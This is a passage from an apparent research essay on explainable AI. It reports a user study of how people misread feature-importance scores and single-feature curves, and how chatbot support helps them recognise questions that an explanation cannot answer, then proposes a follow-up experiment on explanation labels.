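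The best evidence on labels comes from interviews with nine people without training in machine learning, reported in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). Participants usually read an explanation correctly but invented answers to questions it couldn't settle. For example, some saw that a feature had lowered a credit score and concluded that the applicant should increase that feature.

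They then ran an experiment with 316 people. Each participant saw either feature-importance scores or curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. A third got only a brief note on what the explanation communicates. Another third could question a chatbot, which told them when they could not answer a question from the explanation and why. For the rest, the chatbot also supplied a second explanation that they could use to answer it. Participants then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognized this.

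| Support before the test | Feature-importance scores | Single-feature curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also gives a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the answerable questions rose too, so the gains don't come only from a habit of answering "cannot tell". Among participants shown feature-importance scores, for instance, that accuracy rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot. Participants given the brief note, the closest of the three to an ordinary label, failed to recognize most of the unanswerable questions. Those given the full chatbot failed to recognize more than a third, even though they had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

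Xuan and colleagues did not test labels that state the sampling choice. A suitable experiment could use a benefits system whose rules are public, so that the causal links between features are known. Participants would see marginal, conditional or causal scores for the same decision, with or without a plain label such as "these scores describe changes to the form, not changes in your life". They would then answer three questions about a feature, each with a "cannot tell" option:

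- Would changing this entry alter the decision?
- Would changing this in your life alter it?
- Does this feature help to predict the outcome?

Labels would be enough if people who saw them did about as well as people who received the right kind of explanation for each question, and still did so weeks later when acting from memory. If the people who saw labels did much worse, developers would do better to ask what a person wants to know before choosing the explanation.
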